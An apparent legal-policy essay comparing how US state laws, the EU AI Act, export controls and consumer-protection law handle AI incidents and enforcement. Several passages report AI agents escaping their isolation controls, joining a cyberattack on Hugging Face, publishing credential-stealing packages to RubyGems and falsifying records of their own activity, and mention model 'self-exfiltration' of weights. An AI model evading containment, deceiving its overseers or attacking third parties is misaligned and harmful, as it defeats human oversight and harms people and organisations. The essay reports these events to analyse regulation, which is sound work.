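Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion sells a model in the EU and all three states. The model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. On 1 March 2028, the company's security staff discover that hackers have copied the weights. Nobody has been hurt so far.

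| Law | Must the company report the theft? | To whom? | Deadline for a reportable theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results in death or injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if it results in death or injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's law | Only if it results in death or injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
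| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Yes, if the breach is serious | AI Office | 5 days for companies that signed the code |

If the company had signed the code, it would therefore have to tell the AI Office by 6 March. It would not have to file an incident report with any of the states. If the thieves used the model months later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, the company's state reporting duties would begin then.

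All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That deadline wouldn't help here, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't count as one until someone has been hurt.

SB 53 could still apply in two other ways. The company would have broken the law if the hackers succeeded because it had ignored the security practices in its own framework. The law would also protect a security engineer from retaliation for telling the attorney general about the theft, if the engineer thought it put the public in serious danger. Without such a tip or a news report, the attorney general might never learn of the theft.

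The vetoed SB 1047 was stricter. It would have required the company to report a theft of model weights to the attorney general within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

### A definition written for AI systems

The EU's two answers to the theft come from a drafting problem, which Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains. The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, which is a product built around a model. Legislators first wrote the law for systems. They added the chapter on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but kept a definition of "serious incident" that they had written for systems. It covers four outcomes:

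- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list makes sense for a faulty medical device, but when someone steals a model or a model hacks another company, the only outcome that plausibly fits is harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act is about risk but defines an incident as harm that has already happened.

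The Commission tries to solve the problem in its guidelines by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Its examples include theft of the weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this reading is right because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about dangers it can't see. But the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, so a developer could challenge them.

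The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this interpretation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, it didn't report an earlier one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials.

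It was also unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face incident, since it mainly applies to models on the EU market. The model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, and that a report omitting the internal model would have been of little use. A future incident involving only unreleased models might go unreported.

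The definition is an example of the poor fit that critics expect from broad laws, because legislators reused a term from one part of the AI Act in a part with different needs. But California's legislators, who were writing only about frontier models, excluded the same theft much more plainly. The EU chapter's advantage is that its regulator could issue guidelines to fill the gap. A narrow law can give its regulator similar powers, and New York's partly does.

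The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports of stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks and models that get around their developers' controls, even if nobody is hurt. It prefers to base reporting on events that a company can observe, rather than on judgements about whether an incident "materially increased" a catastrophic risk. It also wants the reporting duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because smaller models may soon match the abilities of today's largest ones.

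### Complaints and investigations so far

The first public complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for a model with that rating.

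OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

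This case shows that a company's own framework can be as hard to enforce as a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, so a company might benefit from its own unclear drafting.

The Hugging Face incident led to more official action. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, criticised the choice of a narrower law. The SB 53 category closest to the incident is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own activity, but the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that the agents' deception didn't.

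Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation of the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation need not depend on the duty to report incidents. OpenAI's framework has to address models that get around oversight during internal use, so failing to follow it could itself be a violation. Bonta could also use California's more general laws.

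His office may soon be better able to judge such questions. It plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly expanding its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

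The incident has also changed the debate about SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants a stronger version of it. A state executive order directs officials to recommend a new definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover events like the one at Hugging Face.

In the EU, the main known steps are OpenAI's incident report and the reported requests for information in September. New York's law isn't yet in force, and Illinois's framework and audit duties won't take effect for more than a year.

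### Export controls against Anthropic

The US government has acted against frontier models much faster by using export controls, a general power to restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to other countries and to foreign nationals. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

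OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government early access to new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's article concludes that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal supports the view that general powers have fewer gaps, since the department didn't need a law on frontier models or a definition of an incident. But it created little accountability in Bovens's sense of having to answer for one's conduct. The government can restrict exports without proving that a developer broke a safety rule, so other developers may learn little about what to do differently. The public may not learn much either, since The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework.

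### Is it enough to follow one's own plan?

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that safety frameworks used to be voluntary promises. A large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Outsiders can compare the developer's conduct with its published framework, as the Midas Project did. A company can also update a framework faster than legislators can amend a statute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this kind of transparency as a first step that provides evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

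The main objection is that each company chooses its own standard. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release a model that scores 30 percent, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although its model is just as dangerous. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise as little as possible.

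Companies can also revise their promises. Under SB 53, a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The first developer could raise its limit to 40 percent, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. Journalists, customers and employees might object, but the attorney general would have a weak case.

Compliance is also hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires so little that a violation would be especially embarrassing.

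Illinois's audits should help with verification. The law firm Akerman compares them to American securities law, under which companies must disclose information but the government doesn't decide which investments are good. Similarly, an auditor wouldn't decide whether a developer's promises are good enough. The auditor could catch the developer that broke its 20 percent promise, but would have to report that the one with the vague promise had complied.

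SB 53 therefore holds companies accountable for breaking the commitments in their safety frameworks, but not for making weak ones. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company's precautions were inadequate, and the AI Act lets the AI Office do so now. This makes the duty vaguer and gives the enforcer more work, and the AI Office has only a few dozen people to do it. A state could get some of the same benefit by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as a maximum score on a particular test, though its law would still cover only frontier models.

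Congress may replace the state laws before any state tries this. Dunne describes a June 2026 draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would combine the three states' requirements and override other state law. Federally licensed organisations would audit the largest developers and assess their models against safety requirements before release.

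## Older consumer-protection laws applied to AI

The broadest laws that American enforcers use against AI companies don't mention AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act has forbidden "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938, and every state has a similar law. The FTC and state attorneys general have used these laws in AI cases against a pharmacy chain, a student lender, a medical software company and OpenAI, which suggests that breadth alone doesn't weaken enforcement. The first three cases ended in settlements, and the suits against OpenAI are recent.

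### Deception and unfairness

The test for deception comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone. It can often build a case from an advertisement and the company's own test results.

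Unfairness is harder to prove. The statute, which the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* quotes, sets three conditions:

- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Suppose a budgeting app's AI feature wrongly cancels the insurance of 1,000 customers, who lose $500 each, or $500,000 in total. The customers couldn't have avoided the loss if the company never told them about the feature. If the feature saves the other 99,000 customers $2 each, the benefit is $198,000, less than the loss, so the practice is probably unfair. If it saves them $20 each, the benefit is almost $2 million, and the FTC would have to argue that a cheap fix could have prevented the errors while preserving the savings.

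Both tests are standards, so whoever applies them decides much of what the law means. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but most of the state laws also let consumers sue.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

From at least 2012 until 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. Employees uploaded pictures of tens of thousands of people, including blurry shots from phones or security cameras. When the system matched a customer to a picture, staff received an alert on their phones. Most entries in the database included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

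Rite Aid's system made obvious mistakes. The FTC said it sent more than 900 alerts for a single picture in five days, from over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. One supplier had said in writing that it did not guarantee accuracy, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked whether anyone had tested the product.

The FTC sued in December 2023, and its main claim was unfairness. Its allegations correspond closely to the legal test:

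| Part of the case | Allegations |
|---|---|
| Conduct | Rite Aid didn't test the system, enforce picture quality, track false matches or train staff properly about them |
| Substantial injury | Staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers, and sent some away without their medicines |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it |
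| Not outweighed by benefits | Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe that any particular alert was accurate |

No court weighed the harm against the benefits, because Rite Aid settled. According to the FTC, the settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later uses another biometric surveillance system, it must notify people it adds to the database, answer their complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks.

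The unfairness test let the FTC address a harm that a narrower law might not have covered. For example, a store could obtain the consent that Illinois's biometric law requires and still accuse the wrong people. The FTC could also object that false matches were more likely in stores in largely Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

But the FTC sued three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system and eleven years after it started. The published terms include no fine and no compensation for the people staff accused. Rite Aid was bankrupt by then, so a large payment may have been impossible anyway.

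### The order against Rytr

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name "Operation AI Comply". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three involved deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud. Another was against DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human lawyer.

The case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, was more unusual. Subscribers could use the tool to write product reviews, and some had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and had acted unfairly by offering a tool that wrote detailed reviews without regard to accuracy. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews. The commission approved the order in December 2024 over the dissents of Republican members Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

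A year later Ferguson was chairman. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that he and Mark Meador, the only members left on the five-seat commission, cancelled the order. They found that customers could use the tool honestly, for example to write a first draft, and that the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or billboards.

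The statute and the complaint were the same in both years, so the reversal is good evidence that enforcement of a broad standard depends on who runs the agency. Politics openly played a part, since the White House had used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr order as the first of these that the FTC cancelled.

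Despite the reversal, commissioners from both parties have pursued companies that lie about their own AI products. Ferguson had voted for the case against DoNotPay, and under his chairmanship the FTC ordered Workado to stop exaggerating the accuracy of its software for detecting AI-written text. In August 2026 Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer advertisers an AI "active listening" service, according to the FTC (2026). The commissioners disagree about companies whose tools other people might misuse. The complaint against Rytr also had a real weakness, since it identified no consumer whom a fake review had misled.

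A specific statute can settle that disagreement, as the EU's ban on nudification tools does. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a later majority on the commission could revive the theory it used against Rytr without any change in the law.

### Steering a chatbot's answers

In July 2026, Ferguson's FTC also proposed a broad theory of deception in a draft policy statement. The FTC said that AI companies could be deceiving consumers who expect objective answers if they steer their systems towards undisclosed ideological goals. It also suggested that section 5 may override state laws that require companies to alter AI output. The announcement cites Colorado's AI Act, which legislators had replaced in May.

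Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the draft doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the draft would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which answers are accurate enough. EFF also warns that the draft's vague wording would help officials put informal pressure on developers.

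The draft may give later commissions more power than the current one intended. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that consumers may also expect a chatbot to keep their data secure or to recommend products without favouring advertisers. If selling a chatbot implies a promise of unbiased answers, it could imply these promises too. Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, contrasts the draft with Ferguson's earlier opposition to a case about Snapchat's chatbot. The FTC's complaint in that case isn't public, but around the same time Utah, Texas and Arkansas took action against Snapchat's owner, alleging that the company had called the chatbot safe for children even though it gave advice on hiding drugs and alcohol from parents. State enforcers can keep pursuing a harm when the FTC's leaders are reluctant.

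### A medical note-taker and a student lender

Texas was the first state to settle a case about deceptive marketing of AI software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The case was against Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* states that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

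Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which Texas considered "likely inaccurate". The figure would have been hard to verify, because an auditor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95 percent confident of it. Deception law made the case easier because the state could ask for the evidence behind the precise number Pieces had chosen, without having to decide how accurate medical software should be.

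The September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to explain what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. HIPAA Journal reports that the agreement lasts five years but that the state can end it after one if the company asks. A competitor that made no accuracy claims would have given Texas much less to investigate, even if its software made more mistakes.

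Massachusetts took on a harder problem, bias in lending. Its attorney general investigated Earnest, a student-loan company, under the state's consumer-protection law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* makes four main allegations:

- Until 2017, Earnest scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.
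- Until 2023, it automatically rejected applicants who didn't have at least a green card.
- It gave some rejected applicants the wrong reasons, because employees had to choose from a menu that omitted the real ones.
- It never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups.

Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. It must also test its lending models every year, keep an inventory of them, and set up a team to oversee them. These duties bind only Earnest, but they resemble the risk programmes and yearly assessments that Colorado dropped in 2026.

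Several of the allegations against Earnest relied on a more specific law, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The state's broad law let its attorney general enforce these duties. The Trump administration rejects fair-lending claims based only on unequal effects, as Spencer Fane notes, so similar cases may now depend on the states.

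### The 2026 cases against chatbot companies

The largest group of cases began on 14 October 2026, when eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

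Arizona's complaint applies the two old tests to several harms at once. Zweifel-Keegan summarises its claims:

| Legal test | Arizona's allegations |
|---|---|
| Deception | False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight |
| Deception by omission | Hidden design features, such as flattery, that make users dependent |
| Unfairness | An addictive product without adequate testing or age checks |
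| Unfairness | Unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice |
| Deception | Failure to secure test environments, and concealment of the hacking incidents that followed |

The last claim covers hacking incidents that California's frontier-model law may have missed, but Arizona still has to connect the hacking to something OpenAI led consumers to believe.

The eight states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts certain safeguards. OpenAI replies that it already has protections for teenagers, that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that it wants policies for the whole industry. States had success with similar legal theories against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

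States are also using professional licensing laws against AI products that pose as licensed professionals. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) cites Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, as a leading example.

Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy, which complicates enforcement. In October, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale of the business protect children and users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could lift the restrictions, whereas a statute requiring them would bind any buyer regardless of the terms of the sale.

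### Is existing law enough?

Dickinson, who would leave most AI problems to the courts, argues that technology-specific statutes tend to favour the large companies that help shape them, and that legislators write them before anyone knows how the technology will develop. Manatt concludes from Pieces that states don't need new legislation to regulate AI.

The cases support this argument on coverage, since enforcers have applied the same few words to false face matches, error rates, loan scores and chatbots without any amendment for AI. The cases give weaker support to Dickinson's preference for courts. Dickinson lists biased government enforcement among the dangers of new technology laws, but an agency enforcing a vague old law can be biased too.

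Companies also get little warning of what general law requires. The FTC published a warning about biometric surveillance in 2023, three years after Rite Aid had shut its system down. Andrews reports in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that Jared Rinehimer, an assistant attorney general in Massachusetts, said even a patchwork of specific state laws gives businesses some rules to follow.

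Enforcement usually starts after someone has suffered harm. The FTC could act sooner, because the unfairness test also covers practices that are only "likely" to cause injury. But companies have no general duty to send the agency risk assessments or incident reports, so it may not know what to investigate. Once it suspects a problem, it can demand documents. In October it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each about security incidents and safeguards.

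Federal consumer-protection law also has weak penalties. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court made it much harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. A company that earned $10 million from a deceptive AI feature might only have to stop. The FTC can seek fines if the company later breaks an FTC order, or if it breaks a more specific rule. Congress made fines available under the Take It Down Act by treating a platform's failure to remove an image as a breach of an FTC rule. Many state laws allow penalties for a first breach.

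Precedent also grows slowly when cases settle. Kaplow's analysis suggests that standards become easier to apply as courts explain them, but the Rite Aid, Pieces and Earnest settlements didn't require a court to decide what the law requires of AI. In 2025 Nicholas Farnsworth, a lawyer whom Andrews quotes, said that few court cases had analysed AI under traditional laws. The suits against OpenAI could change this if any reach trial.

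### Breadth with an established enforcer

When AI products appeared, the FTC and the attorneys general already had investigators, powers to demand documents, and decades of decisions about false advertising. Texas could settle with Pieces without waiting for technical standards or a new authority, both of which delayed the EU's high-risk duties. A broad law can therefore be applied to AI without a long delay if its enforcer is already at work.

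Enforcers' choice of cases fits the dilution argument better. Most of the FTC's AI cases concern false claims about a product, which are among the easiest breaches to prove. Enforcers with broad laws do sometimes pursue inaccurate or biased systems, as in Rite Aid and Earnest, but both settlements came years after much of the conduct had ended. AI cases also take up time that investigators could spend on other frauds, and counts of AI enforcement don't capture that lost work.
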